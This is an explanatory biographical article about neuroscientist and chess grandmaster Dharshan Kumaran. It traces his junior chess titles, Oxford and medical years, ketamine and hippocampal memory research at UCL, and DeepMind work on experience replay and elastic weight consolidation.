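# Dharshan Kumaran: from medicine and memory research to Google DeepMind

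## Who is Dharshan Kumaran, and how did he come to brain research?

Dharshan Kumaran (born 7 June 1975) is a British neuroscientist and chess grandmaster who works at Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company based in London. He trained in medicine and completed a doctorate at University College London (UCL) on how the brain remembers before joining DeepMind. His recent papers there examine how language models evaluate their own answers. Little has been published about him personally, so most of the outline below relies on chess records and his papers.

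| Years | Career |
|---|---|
| 1986 and 1991 | World under-12 and world under-16 chess champion |
| 1994 to 1999 | Student at Oxford (these are the years on record; he may have arrived earlier or left later) |
| 1997 | Earns the grandmaster title |
| 2002 | Co-writes a short paper on junior hospital doctors and liver biopsy |
| 2003 to 2005 | Co-author of four studies of ketamine and memory |
| From 2005 | Publishes on the hippocampus with Eleanor Maguire, his doctoral supervisor at UCL |
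| From 2015 | Co-author of DeepMind papers, among them those on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess |
| 2025 and 2026 | Papers on confidence in language models |

DeepMind is a company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. At least one online account of Kumaran wrongly describes it as a UCL-led collaboration.

### Memory, brain scans and learning machines

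The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each of the brain's temporal lobes, at the sides of the head. People need it to form new memories of events and to find their way around. Someone who loses it on both sides can usually still hold a conversation, but may not remember it a few minutes later.

Episodic memory is memory for particular events, such as a dinner last Tuesday and who sat where. It differs from general knowledge, such as knowing that Paris is the capital of France, which people keep without remembering when they learned it. It also differs from working memory, which holds a few items in mind for some seconds, such as a phone number someone is about to dial. Psychologists distinguish between encoding an episode, when the brain first forms the memory, and retrieving it later.

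Much of Kumaran's work on these subjects used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly. Active nerve cells draw in oxygen-rich blood, which behaves differently in a magnetic field from blood that has given up its oxygen. The scanner detects this difference with a lag of several seconds. The image is made up of voxels, blocks a few millimetres across that each cover a very large number of cells. Researchers typically scan people in two conditions that differ in one mental step and look for voxels where the signal also differs. They can also look at the pattern across many voxels at once. In his UCL thesis *Neural processes underpinning episodic memory* (2009), Hassabis reported that he could use the pattern of activity in the hippocampus to tell individual memories apart.

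A scan can show that a brain region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. To test that, researchers have to change the brain or study people whose brains have already been changed by illness or injury. Kumaran took part in both kinds of research, with the drug ketamine and later with patients.

The other half of his career concerns artificial neural networks, which are computer programs built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The output is *y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s the weights, *b* an adjustable constant and *f* a simple fixed function. Training sets the weights. In the most common kind, the weights start out random, and an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output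 and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The algorithm often repeats this millions of times.

In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, learns from rewards. It observes its situation, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a number as a reward, but nobody tells it which action would have been right. It is trained to maximize the total *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …, where the *r*'s are the rewards at successive steps and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In chess, for example, the only natural reward comes at the end of the game, so the agent has to learn which of its forty or so moves led to it. Researchers can combine reinforcement learning with neural networks by letting a network choose the agent's actions.

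### Chess

Kumaran was a junior chess champion long before he worked on machines that play chess. According to British Chess News' *Happy Birthday GM Dharshan Kumaran (07-vi-1975)*, he won the world under-12 title in 1986 and the under-16 title in 1991, and shared third place in the world under-20 championship in 1994. That page takes its dates from an online encyclopedia, but there is older evidence for the two titles. In 1994, the chess columnist Leonard Barden described Kumaran in *The Field* as a "double junior world champion". John Saunders, who runs an archive of British chess, reprints Barden's report in BritBase's *112th Varsity Match*.

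The birthday page also has a photograph from about 1986, possibly from an event that Lloyds Bank sponsored. It shows Kumaran, then about eleven, with Lawrence Cooper, Cathy Haslinger and Demis Hassabis, who was about ten and later co-founded DeepMind. So Kumaran and Hassabis were in the same junior chess circle some twenty years before they published research together, though the photograph doesn't show how well they knew each other.

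Kumaran took longer to become a grandmaster than his junior results had suggested. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, his column for *The Independent*, recalled that Kumaran had shared first place in the 1993 British Championship, lost the play-off to Michael Hennigan and rarely shown the same form since. In June 1997, while still at Oxford, he played in a tournament in Drury Lane, London, where he needed to win in the last round to reach the required score of six points. He won with the black pieces and tied for second place.

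Some chess biographies of him are unreliable. Red Hot Pawn's *GM Dharshan Kumaran* states that he became a grandmaster in 1998 at the age of 19, but he was at least 22 that year. It places him second in the world under-10 championship in 1989, the year he turned 14. It dates his move to DeepMind to 2016, but he co-wrote a DeepMind paper published in *Nature* in 2015. It also describes him as a medical doctor and credits him with a chess program that contributed to the engine Rybka, without a source for either claim.

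### Oxford and hospital medicine

Oddly enough, the best dated evidence for his student years also comes from chess. Kumaran appears in BritBase as Oxford's top board against Cambridge in 1994 and in every year from 1996 to 1999, with two wins, three draws and no losses. In March 1994 he was at Keble College. By March 1996, as BritBase's *114th Varsity Match* records, he had moved to Green College, and Saunders, in *117th Varsity Match*, still has him there in March 1999. (The archive's summary list puts him under Keble for all five matches, which looks like a simplification.)

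The college Kumaran moved to, Green, was a graduate college with close ties to medicine. It merged with Templeton College in 2008, and the merged college still takes medical students. Green Templeton College's *Alumni Profile* of the doctor Ben Maruthappu, for example, records that he joined in 2009 to study clinical medicine. Oxford's standard medical course lasts six years, with most of the science in the first half and the hospital training in the second, and students may change college in between. Five years or more at the university, with a move to Green along the way, fits that course well. It would also fit a first degree in another subject followed by research, since the match records list colleges and not subjects. It is therefore likely, but not documented, that Kumaran read medicine at Oxford.

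Firmer evidence of hospital work dates from 2002, when Haniffa, Kumaran, Tamin and Alexander published a two-page paper, *Junior doctors' experience of percutaneous liver biopsy*, in the journal *Clinical Medicine*. In a percutaneous biopsy, a doctor passes a needle through the skin to take a small sample of liver. The procedure is routine but carries some risk of bleeding, so the experience of the junior doctors who perform it matters on a hospital ward. Kumaran, a chess player with an academic interest in the brain, would have had little reason to write about it unless he worked in or near a hospital. The author list doesn't show his grade or his hospital.

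The year he qualified is unclear, as are the posts he held afterwards and whether he had a clinical research fellowship, which is how British doctors usually move from clinical work to a doctorate.

### Ketamine and memory

His first papers on memory came soon after. Between 2003 and 2005 Kumaran co-authored four studies of ketamine with R. A. E. Honey, G. D. Honey, the psychiatrists Paul Fletcher and Edward Bullmore, and others. Fletcher and Bullmore worked at Cambridge, so Kumaran may well have spent some time there between Oxford and London. His post is uncertain. Studies of this kind need a medically qualified person present while the drug is given, and he may have filled that role, but this is a guess. He is listed fifth or sixth on each paper, a position that usually goes to a contributor rather than the person who led the work.

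Ketamine is an anaesthetic that blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein on nerve cells that helps the connections between them to strengthen. Most neuroscientists think that new memories depend on this strengthening. People given doses too low for anaesthesia stay awake but temporarily perceive and think differently. In a review of ketamine's effects on memory, Morgan and Curran (2006) wrote that scientists were interested in the drug because it powerfully affects memory, might serve as a model of schizophrenia and was becoming more popular as a recreational drug.

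Researchers would give such a drug to healthy people to help them study schizophrenia. Patients with schizophrenia often have trouble with memory and with organising their thoughts, but most have also lived with the illness and taken medication for years, so the effects of long illness and medication are hard to separate. If a short infusion causes similar trouble in a healthy person, researchers can study it without those influences and compare each person with and without the drug. However, a drug state that lasts an hour or two may not arise in the same way as an illness that can last for decades, and Morgan and Curran called the model only "putative".

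In *Subdissociative dose ketamine produces a deficit in manipulation but not maintenance* (2003), Honey, Turner and colleagues tested 11 healthy volunteers. "Subdissociative" means below the dose at which people feel cut off from their surroundings. Over three visits, each volunteer received one infusion of placebo, one of a lower dose of ketamine and one of a higher dose. The study was randomised and double-blind, so neither the volunteers nor the people testing them knew which infusion was which. On every visit the volunteers did working-memory tasks with verbal, visual and spatial material, along with tests of long-term memory, planning, attention and perception.

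On ketamine, the volunteers could still hold information in mind but were worse at working on it. The difference is roughly that between repeating a string of letters and putting them into alphabetical order. This was evidence against the simplest explanation, that the drug just makes people drowsy and worse at everything. Because each person served as their own comparison, 11 people could be enough to reveal a sizeable deficit. But a small impairment could easily go unnoticed in a group that size, so the result doesn't show that the ability to hold information in mind was unaffected.

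Later research has mostly supported the finding. Morgan and Curran saw an emerging consensus that a single dose of ketamine impairs people's ability to manipulate information in working memory and encode events into episodic memory, although the studies were few and their methods varied. *Hippocampal subfield differences in people with and without recreational ketamine use*, a more recent imaging study, treats both effects as established and reports a related pattern in habitual users. They did worse than others on the "2-back" task, in which people say whether each item matches the one two places before it, but about as well on an easier version. This is weaker evidence than a placebo-controlled experiment would provide, because habitual users may differ from other people in many ways besides their ketamine use.

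In patients with depression, nine of 16 trials found significantly better working memory after ketamine treatment, according to the review *Cognitive effects of intravenous Ketamine in treatment-resistant depression*. The gains often came with better mood, and depression itself makes it harder to concentrate. An improvement that comes from depression lifting is not evidence against an impairment in healthy people on the day of the infusion.

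The Cambridge group then began scanning its volunteers. In *Acute ketamine administration alters the brain responses to executive demands* (2004), Honey, Honey and colleagues gave healthy people a placebo or enough ketamine to reach 50 or 100 nanograms per millilitre of blood plasma. The volunteers did a verbal working-memory task that required more mental control on some trials than others, and ketamine changed how their brains responded to those demands. This went a step beyond an ordinary fMRI study because the researchers altered the brain's chemistry themselves and could observe the effects.

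Two further papers, both from 2005, covered ketamine's effects on episodic memory rather than working memory. One tested whether the damage depended on how deeply people had processed the material when they first encountered it, and on how the researchers tested them afterwards. The other, an fMRI study, found that ketamine disrupted the roles of the frontal lobes and hippocampus in encoding and retrieving episodes. That same year Kumaran published his first paper with Maguire, on whether the human hippocampus mainly maps space or stores relations between things of any kind.

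## What did he find out about memory before DeepMind?

Eleanor Maguire (1970–2025), who supervised Kumaran's doctorate, was an Irish neuropsychologist best known for her research on London taxi drivers, who must memorise 15,800 streets and 468 set routes to earn a licence. Frith (2025), in *Eleanor Maguire*, recounts how she compared the brains of 16 drivers with those of 16 other people and found that the back of the hippocampus was larger in the drivers. People with an unusual hippocampus might be more likely to take up the job, so she later followed trainees for three to four years. That part of the brain grew in those who qualified, but not in those who failed or in people who never trained.

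Maguire preferred tasks that resembled everyday life, and her group combined scans of healthy volunteers with tests of patients whose hippocampus was damaged.

### Maps or relations

Research on rats and research on people had led to different views of the hippocampus. In rats, John O'Keefe of UCL had discovered place cells, nerve cells that each fire when the animal is at a particular spot. In people, the best-known evidence came from a patient called HM. Surgeons had removed his hippocampus and some surrounding tissue on both sides of the brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer remember the events of his daily life.

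In their cognitive map theory, O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that the hippocampus holds a map of the surroundings. According to *Hippocampal relational memory and spatial reconstruction*, a recent review, the map in their theory is a system of coordinates in ordinary geometric space, which an animal can use to find its way and to organise what it knows about a place. Neal Cohen, Howard Eichenbaum and other supporters of the rival relational theory thought that the hippocampus links items of any kind. They saw the distance between two houses as only one example of a relation, alongside the order of two events or the friendship between two people.

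The theories make different predictions about a task that involves many relations but no space, and in 2005 Kumaran and Maguire devised one. Volunteers in a scanner worked out the best route between their friends' homes, or between the friends themselves through mutual acquaintances. Both tasks involved planning a path through a network, but the hippocampus became more active only when the network was spatial. Kumaran and Maguire concluded that the hippocampus favours spatial relations, as the map theory predicts.

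That was reasonable evidence for the map theory, but a region can contribute to a task without producing a difference that fMRI picks up. Two years later, Kumaran, Maguire and others tested patients with hippocampal damage on a learning task in which the outcome depended on a combination of elements, not any single one. The combination involved positions in space in one version of the task but not in the other. The patients were about equally impaired on both. If the hippocampus handled only space, they should have managed the non-spatial version.

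### Expectation and surprise

In their best-known experiments from these years, Kumaran and Maguire studied novelty rather than navigation, particularly the novelty of familiar things in a new arrangement, such as a photograph that has moved from a side table to the mantelpiece. Every object in the room is familiar, so a person can notice the change only by comparing the room with a memory of it.

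Theorists had proposed how the hippocampus might do this. Its subregion CA3 would retrieve what usually comes next, and the neighbouring subregion CA1 would compare that prediction with sensory information arriving through the nearby entorhinal cortex. But the hippocampus might instead respond to anything new. To tell these possibilities apart, Kumaran and Maguire needed two kinds of novelty, only one of which contradicted a specific expectation.

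Gross (2006), in *How the Human Brain Detects Unexpected Events*, describes the design of their experiment, which appeared in *PLoS Biology*. Volunteers lay in the scanner and watched for a target, a task that had nothing to do with the order of the pictures. They saw four objects one after another, say an umbrella, a kettle, a drum and a chair. After a short delay the same four objects came round again, in one of three orders:

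| Second showing | Example | What the volunteer could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | umbrella, kettle, drum, chair | The expected objects appear |
| Half-new order | umbrella, kettle, chair, drum | The third object is a surprise |
| Entirely new order | drum, umbrella, chair, kettle | No familiar opening to build on |

The researchers used nearly 1,000 images, so each volunteer saw any object only twice and had no chance to learn the sequences by repetition.

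The hippocampus responded most to the half-new order. If it responded to novelty in general, the entirely new order should have produced the largest response. In the half-new order, hippocampal activity for the first two objects was the same as in a repeated sequence, then rose sharply at the third, when the chair appeared in place of the drum. In a separate experiment outside the scanner, people also reacted more slowly at that point. The entorhinal cortex, by contrast, seemed to respond to new sequences of either kind.

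The timing is the strongest evidence, because the response came when the expectation failed. It also suggests that the hippocampus uses the beginning of a sequence to retrieve the rest, even when nobody has asked the person to remember it. The claim about CA3 and CA1 is less certain, since a voxel in an ordinary scan is too coarse to show one subregion passing a prediction to the other. The entirely new order may also have created expectations, because a single object could still have reminded a volunteer of what had followed it before, although two objects in the right order presumably gave a stronger cue.

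Kumaran and Maguire published another experiment in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2007 and again concluded that this kind of comparison explains how the hippocampus responds to new combinations of familiar things. *Surprised at All the Entropy*, a later paper by other researchers, reported a similar pattern. Familiar films that took an unexpected course produced more hippocampal activity than completely new ones.

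Kumaran and Maguire suggested in 2007 that the hippocampus might detect events that break a more abstract regularity, as well as those that contradict a particular memory. Varga, Raykov and colleagues tested this in three fMRI experiments, reported in *Hippocampus responds to mismatches with predictions based on episodic memories* (2025). The hippocampus showed no special response when people watched everyday activities unfold in an odd way, even though the sequence contradicted common knowledge about them. But it did respond briefly to the odd versions when people had first memorised specific normal sequences. These results support the original finding and count against the suggestion about abstract regularities.

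### Memory and imagination

Demis Hassabis was also a doctoral student of Maguire's, and Kumaran had known of him since at least their junior chess days. Their best-known joint study began with an old idea in psychology, that people rebuild an episode from its parts each time they remember it. If so, someone who can't remember the past might also struggle to imagine an event that never happened.

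Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five men with amnesia and damage to both hippocampi, along with ten healthy men, two matched to each patient by age, education and IQ. (Frith's memoir gives the number of patients as ten, which was the number of controls.) An interviewer read out a short cue, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and asked the person to imagine the scene and describe it in as much detail as possible. Of the ten scenarios, seven were ordinary settings such as a museum, a pub or a forest, and three were plausible events in the person's own future, such as one next weekend. The interviewer told everyone to invent something new and not to describe a memory.

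The researchers counted the details in each description and combined the count with other ratings into a score for overall richness. They also gave people a list of statements about what they had imagined, such as that they could see the whole scene or that it was a collection of separate images. They used the answers to calculate an index of spatial coherence.

| Average score | Patients | Controls |
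|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.54 | 45.06 |
| Statements about where things were | 2.38 | 5.28 |
| Spatial coherence | 0.10 | 3.68 |
| Scorer's judgment of quality (0 to 10) | 3.88 | 7.13 |
| Own sense of being there (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 3.65 |

The patients could name things that belong on a beach or in a market, but they couldn't combine them into a single scene. They found the task no harder than the controls did, and felt almost as present in what they imagined. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting that holds the parts of a real or imagined experience together.

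The patients could have done poorly because they forgot what they had imagined so far, so the researchers left a card with the cue on the table and checked that each patient still remembered the task and his own description. The patients also didn't repeat themselves, as forgetful people might. To test whether the patients were unable to recall what such places contain, the researchers gave one of them photographs, sounds and smells that suited the scene, and he did no better.

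The study had weaknesses too. The main scorer knew which participants were patients, and a second scorer, who didn't know, checked the descriptions of only two people. Scans showed no damage next to the hippocampus, but Hassabis and colleagues acknowledged that scans can't prove the rest of the brain works normally.

One of the five patients, P01, imagined new scenes as well as his controls did. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that some of his hippocampus still worked, and a separate scan had shown activity there as he learned new facts. Because he had severe amnesia, they also cited him as evidence that people don't need to recall their own past to imagine a scene. If both points are right, a damaged hippocampus can work well enough for imagining but not for remembering. The explanation based on remaining tissue is hard to refute, because hardly any patient has lost the whole hippocampus.

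Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, later studied a similar patient, Jon, who has had amnesia since childhood. Like P01, he had lost about half the volume of the hippocampus on each side, kept some ability to recognise things and showed activity in the remaining tissue. He too could imagine rich and coherent scenes. This made P01's result look less like a fluke, though a brain injured in childhood may reorganise in ways an adult brain can't.

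Larry Squire's group in San Diego raised a stronger challenge in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future* (2010). They reported that their patients with hippocampal damage could describe possible future events in about as much detail as healthy people. The patients also remembered the distant past well and had trouble mainly with recent events. This memory pattern fits the traditional theory that the hippocampus is needed for a memory only until other parts of the brain have taken it over. On that theory, people should be able to imagine a beach without a hippocampus, because general knowledge of beaches is stored elsewhere.

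Maguire and Hassabis responded in a letter to the same journal in 2011, and Squire, McDuff and Frascino answered them in *Reply to Maguire and Hassabis* (2011), but the disagreement continued. The two groups had studied different patients, and damage outside the hippocampus could explain why some did worse than others. Their tasks also differed. Patients who can choose what to imagine may pick something familiar, while those in the UCL study had to imagine whatever scene the interviewer named. Counting details could also miss the problem the UCL group thought most important, that the details didn't fit together.

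Several later studies have found that other patients had difficulty imagining the future. Perhaps the best evidence for Maguire's side comes from a task on which patients did better than healthy people. Most people who look at a photograph of a scene remember seeing slightly more of the surroundings than it showed, apparently because they automatically imagine what lies beyond the edges. Maguire reasoned that people who can't construct scenes should make this mistake less often. Frith reports that seven patients with hippocampal damage did remember the pictures more accurately than controls, which would be odd if their only problem were poor memory.

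Kumaran, Hassabis and Maguire also scanned healthy volunteers as they imagined scenes and recalled real events. Both tasks activated a network that included the hippocampus. Some areas at the front and back of the brain were active only for real memories, and these areas may help people tell what happened to them from what they made up.

### Framing and choice

Alongside his memory research, Kumaran researched decision-making with Benedetto De Martino, Ben Seymour and Raymond Dolan, also at UCL. In *Frames, biases, and rational decision-making in the human brain* (*Science*, 2006), they studied the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

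On each trial, volunteers in a scanner were told they had received a sum of money, for example £50. They could take a sure option or gamble for the whole amount. The sure option was worded either as "keep £20" or as "lose £30", both of which leave £20. The gamble offered a 40% chance of keeping all £50, so it was also worth £20 on average (0.4 × £50). People gambled on about 43% of trials when the sure option was worded as a gain and on about 62% when it was worded as a loss, although the wording should have made no difference.

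The amygdala, which sits in front of the hippocampus and is important for emotion, was more active when people chose in line with the wording. People who were less swayed by the wording had more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. De Martino, Kumaran and their co-authors concluded that emotion contributes to the bias and that the prefrontal cortex may help to limit it. Their conclusion is plausible, but the amygdala is active in many situations, so its activity is only indirect evidence of emotion. De Martino has since worked with Kumaran on confidence in language models.

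### From single episodes to general knowledge

In *Tracking the emergence of conceptual knowledge during human decision making* (2009), Kumaran, Jennifer Summerfield, Hassabis and Maguire studied memory and decision-making together. Volunteers predicted sun or rain from patterns of abstract shapes and learned from the outcomes. They could memorise each pattern separately or work out the rules that connected the patterns. The researchers then replaced the shapes with new ones but kept the same structure. Someone who had grasped that structure could learn the new patterns faster than someone who had only memorised the old ones and would have to start again.

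As people discovered the structure, activity increased in the hippocampus and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps people judge the value of options. The two regions also worked more closely together. But only activity in the hippocampus was related to how well people applied their knowledge to the new shapes. So a structure that psychologists associated with memory for single events seemed to help people learn general concepts too.

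This didn't fit easily with a leading theory. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly had proposed that the brain has complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores single episodes, and the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, slowly extracts what they have in common. The hippocampus gives each episode a distinct code, a process called pattern separation, so that similar memories, such as where you parked on Monday and on Tuesday, don't get mixed up. But if the hippocampus keeps memories apart, it is hard to see how it could help people connect them.

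Kumaran and McClelland offered an answer with a model called REMERGE, described in *Generalization through the recurrent interaction of episodic memories* (*Psychological Review*, 2012). The model keeps the separate codes and adds recurrence, meaning that activity flows back and forth between the stored episodes and the items they contain.

Suppose that someone sees Anna (A) with Ben (B) on Monday, and Ben with Clara (C) on Tuesday. The model has one unit for each person and one for each episode, AB and BC. Each episode unit is linked in both directions to the two people in it, and to nobody else. When the person later sees Anna alone:

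1. A activates the episode AB.
2. AB sends activity back to its members, including B.
3. B activates the other episode in which it occurred, BC.
4. BC activates C.

Simple numbers can illustrate this. Keep A at 1 and let every other unit take half the sum of the activity that reaches it, so that AB = ½(A + B), B = ½(AB + BC), BC = ½(B + C) and C = ½BC. At first AB rises to 0.5, which brings B to 0.25. BC then reaches 0.125 and C about 0.06. As activity keeps circulating, the values settle at 0.8 for AB, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for BC and 0.2 for C. (Kumaran and McClelland used more complicated equations, in which the episodes also compete with each other.)

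C ends up weaker than B, as it should, because Anna and Clara have never appeared together. A person who appeared in neither episode would stay at zero. The model stores no link between A and C, and its connections do not change. If activity flowed only from people to episodes to an answer, A would retrieve AB, but nothing would activate BC.

Other researchers think people often make the connection earlier. On Tuesday, the sight of Ben may bring Anna to mind, and the brain then stores Anna and Clara together straight away. A 2008 study by Daphna Shohamy and Anthony Wagner supports this view. They reported that activity in the hippocampus and midbrain while people learned overlapping pairs was related to how well they later generalized. The brain could well use both methods. Linking memories in advance makes answers quicker, while linking them on demand keeps the original episodes accurate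 and allows for questions that nobody foresaw. Kumaran and McClelland showed that it's possible to generalize while keeping memories separate, and that their model could reproduce many known results, but they didn't show that the brain actually works this way.

Also in 2012, Kumaran, Hans Melo and Emrah Düzel published a study of how people learn a ranking from pairs. If Anna outranks Ben and Ben outranks Clara, then Anna outranks Clara. Volunteers learned a social hierarchy and a comparable non-social one, then used both to make investment decisions. The amygdala tracked only the social hierarchy, but the hippocampus represented the order of both. In 2005 Kumaran had found no sign that the hippocampus was involved in a task about friends. The new result fit the relational theory better, though the tasks were different and a ranking can also be pictured as positions along a line.

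### After the doctorate

Kumaran wrote his thesis at what was then called the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging, where Maguire's group worked. His papers with her suggest that he finished in about 2007 or 2008. The Brain Research Trust and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, paid for the study of amnesia and imagination. It is unclear who funded Kumaran himself, as a student or afterwards.

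He probably spent some time at Stanford University, where McClelland and Wagner were professors. He published a commentary with Wagner in 2009, presented an early version of the REMERGE model with McClelland in 2010, and shared first authorship of a 2014 brain-imaging paper from Wagner's group on how the frontal and parietal lobes keep track of the task at hand. These collaborations don't prove he held a post at Stanford, since researchers can write together from different continents. He kept working with Maguire, Düzel and others in London over the same years, which suggests that any stay was temporary or that he divided his time.

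## What did he work on at DeepMind before language models?

Kumaran had probably joined DeepMind by the end of 2014. His first paper from the company, about a program that learned to play Atari video games, was accepted by *Nature* in January 2015 and published that February. He kept a connection with UCL for a while afterwards. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) listed him at both Google DeepMind and UCL's Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience, but *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) listed him only at DeepMind that December. The UCL address doesn't show whether the university was paying him, and he may have held an honorary post there.

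### Two learning systems

In a paper with Hassabis and McClelland, Kumaran updated the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex learns slowly. According to the theory, the neocortex learns slowly for two reasons. First, any one experience is a small and possibly misleading sample of the world, so a learner that changes only a little each time gets a better average. Second, in a network with many layers, the right change to one connection depends on all the others, which are still mostly wrong early in training.

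But some things must be learned from a single experience. Kumaran and colleagues gave the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place from then on. If a slow-learning network made large changes to its connections to store this event, it could damage what it had already learned about other, less threatening animals, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The hippocampus can store the encounter separately and later replay it to the neocortex, mixed in with other experiences.

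Mixing old examples with new ones protects what a network has already learned. When it trains only on new examples, nothing corrects a change that spoils its old answers. If old examples are included, that change raises the error on them, and training adjusts the connections to reduce that error. The network gradually finds connection strengths that work for both.

There is good evidence that replay happens in rats. While a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in the same order as on a recent run, but about 20 times faster. Rats also consolidate memories less well when researchers disrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity that carry the replay.

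One of the 2016 paper's three changes to the theory gave the hippocampus a role in generalization, using the model that Kumaran and McClelland had published in 2012. In 2018 Kumaran, Raphael Koster and others looked for the loop of activity that this model depends on, using a very high-resolution scanner that could separate the layers of the entorhinal cortex. They found that retrieved information reappeared in the layers that feed the hippocampus. People whose output and input layers were more strongly coupled were better at linking separate episodes. These findings support the model more directly than the behavioural results it was built to explain, although a correlation across people can't show that the loop produces the inferences.

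A second change concerned how fast the neocortex learns. In experiments by other researchers, rats took several weeks to learn where in an arena to find food of six different flavours. After that, they could learn two new flavours and their places from a single trial each, and they still remembered them after their hippocampus was removed two days later. They did not learn this quickly in an unfamiliar arena. McClelland reproduced the pattern in a simulated network already trained on facts about birds and fish. The network quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, but it took much longer to learn about a bird that swam and couldn't fly, and had to be retrained on the old examples. Kumaran and colleagues therefore concluded that the neocortex learns slowly only when new information conflicts with what it has already learned.

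This revision fits the evidence but makes the theory harder to refute. Some studies had reported that people absorb new material after one night's sleep, even material that doesn't obviously match anything they know. Kumaran and colleagues suggested that sleep had merely strengthened the memories in the hippocampus. That may be right, but a theory that allows both fast and slow learning needs an independent measure of how well new information fits what people already know.

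The third change was to the purpose of replay. Kumaran and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus marks rare but important events and replays them more often than they occurred. For example, a child who has met many friendly dogs and one vicious one still needs to learn from the vicious one. They added that the same process could run out of control in post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Replay in the Atari agent

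The 2016 paper also drew a parallel with the 2015 Atari program, the deep Q-network (DQN). DQN combined reinforcement learning with a neural network that received only the screen image and the score. For each possible action, the network estimated the total future reward, called *Q*. The program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games.

After every move, the program stored what it had seen, its action, the reward and what it saw next in a buffer that held the most recent million of these records. During play it repeatedly drew a small random batch from the buffer and adjusted the network so that each estimate came closer to *r* + *γ* max *Q*, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

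Consecutive moments in a game look much alike, so a network that learns from them in order can adapt too much to whatever is happening on screen. Replaying stored experiences at random breaks up these runs and lets the program learn from each experience many times. When the researchers turned replay off, performance fell to at most about 30% of its former level. Later work improved learning further by replaying surprising experiences more often. Kumaran and colleagues linked this work to their idea about important events.

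Kumaran presented the program as derived from the theory. R&D World quoted him as describing its store of recent play as "a memory buffer akin to the hippocampus". But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay for reinforcement learning by 1992, three years before McClelland and his co-authors published their theory. Neuroscience may still have encouraged DeepMind to use the technique. The buffer is also much simpler than a hippocampus. It keeps exact records, discards the oldest and, in the 2015 version, treats all of them as equally important.

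Kumaran was sixteenth of the 19 authors. The contributions statement lists him among those who wrote the paper, but not among those who conceived the method or developed and tested the algorithms.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The Atari program trained a separate network for each game. A single network that learned the games one after another would forget the earlier ones. Replay was an awkward remedy because the stored experience would have to grow with the number of games. Kirkpatrick, Kumaran and 12 co-authors looked for a method that didn't need the old data.

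They again drew on neuroscience. DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* explains that neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of consolidation. Replay is part of systems consolidation, in which memories become established in the neocortex. In synaptic consolidation, individual connections between nerve cells become harder to change. For example, when a mouse learns a skill, some of the spines on its nerve cells grow and stay enlarged for months. If researchers erase only those spines, the mouse loses the skill.

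Kirkpatrick and colleagues imitated this with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), published in *PNAS* in 2017. While a network learns a new task, EWC minimizes

L(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ∗)²

- L(θ) is the loss, or error, on the new task alone.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight number i, and θᵢ∗ its value at the end of the old task.
- Fᵢ is the importance of that weight to the old task. It comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to a small change in the weight.
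- λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.
- Σᵢ means that the penalties for all the weights are added up.

In effect, a spring ties each weight to its old value, and important weights have stiffer springs. The formula comes from probability theory. Given the old task's data, some settings of the weights are more probable than others, and EWC approximates that distribution with a bell curve centred on the old values. If a weight has to be precise, its curve is narrow and its spring is stiff. The approximation treats the weights as independent of one another, which reduces the computation needed but isn't true of real networks.

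Take a network with only two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task, with F₁ = 1, F₂ = 0.125 and λ = 1. Moving the first weight by 1 costs ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5. Moving the second by the same amount costs 0.0625, an eighth as much. Suppose that the new task requires the weights to add up to 4, with a loss of ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)². Training then gives these results:

| Method | Final weights | Loss on new task | Estimated damage to old task |
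|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 and 2.00 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Equal springs | 1.78 and 1.78 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| EWC | 1.20 and 2.60 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The equal springs both have the average stiffness, 0.5625. EWC mostly changes the weight that matters less, so it does better than equal springs on both tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They made a series of tasks from pictures of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Holding every weight equally close to its old value reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn new tasks. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence, and its error rate grew only modestly.

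They also trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn, and gave each game a score of up to 1 point, which meant human-level play. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, though it didn't match ten networks trained separately. It also used other components, including a separate replay buffer for each game, a module that recognised which game was being played and a few weights reserved for each game, so the digit experiments are a cleaner test of the penalty.

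In another test, the researchers added noise only to weights that were irrelevant to a game according to the Fisher information, and the network still played worse. EWC evidently underestimated how much some weights mattered.

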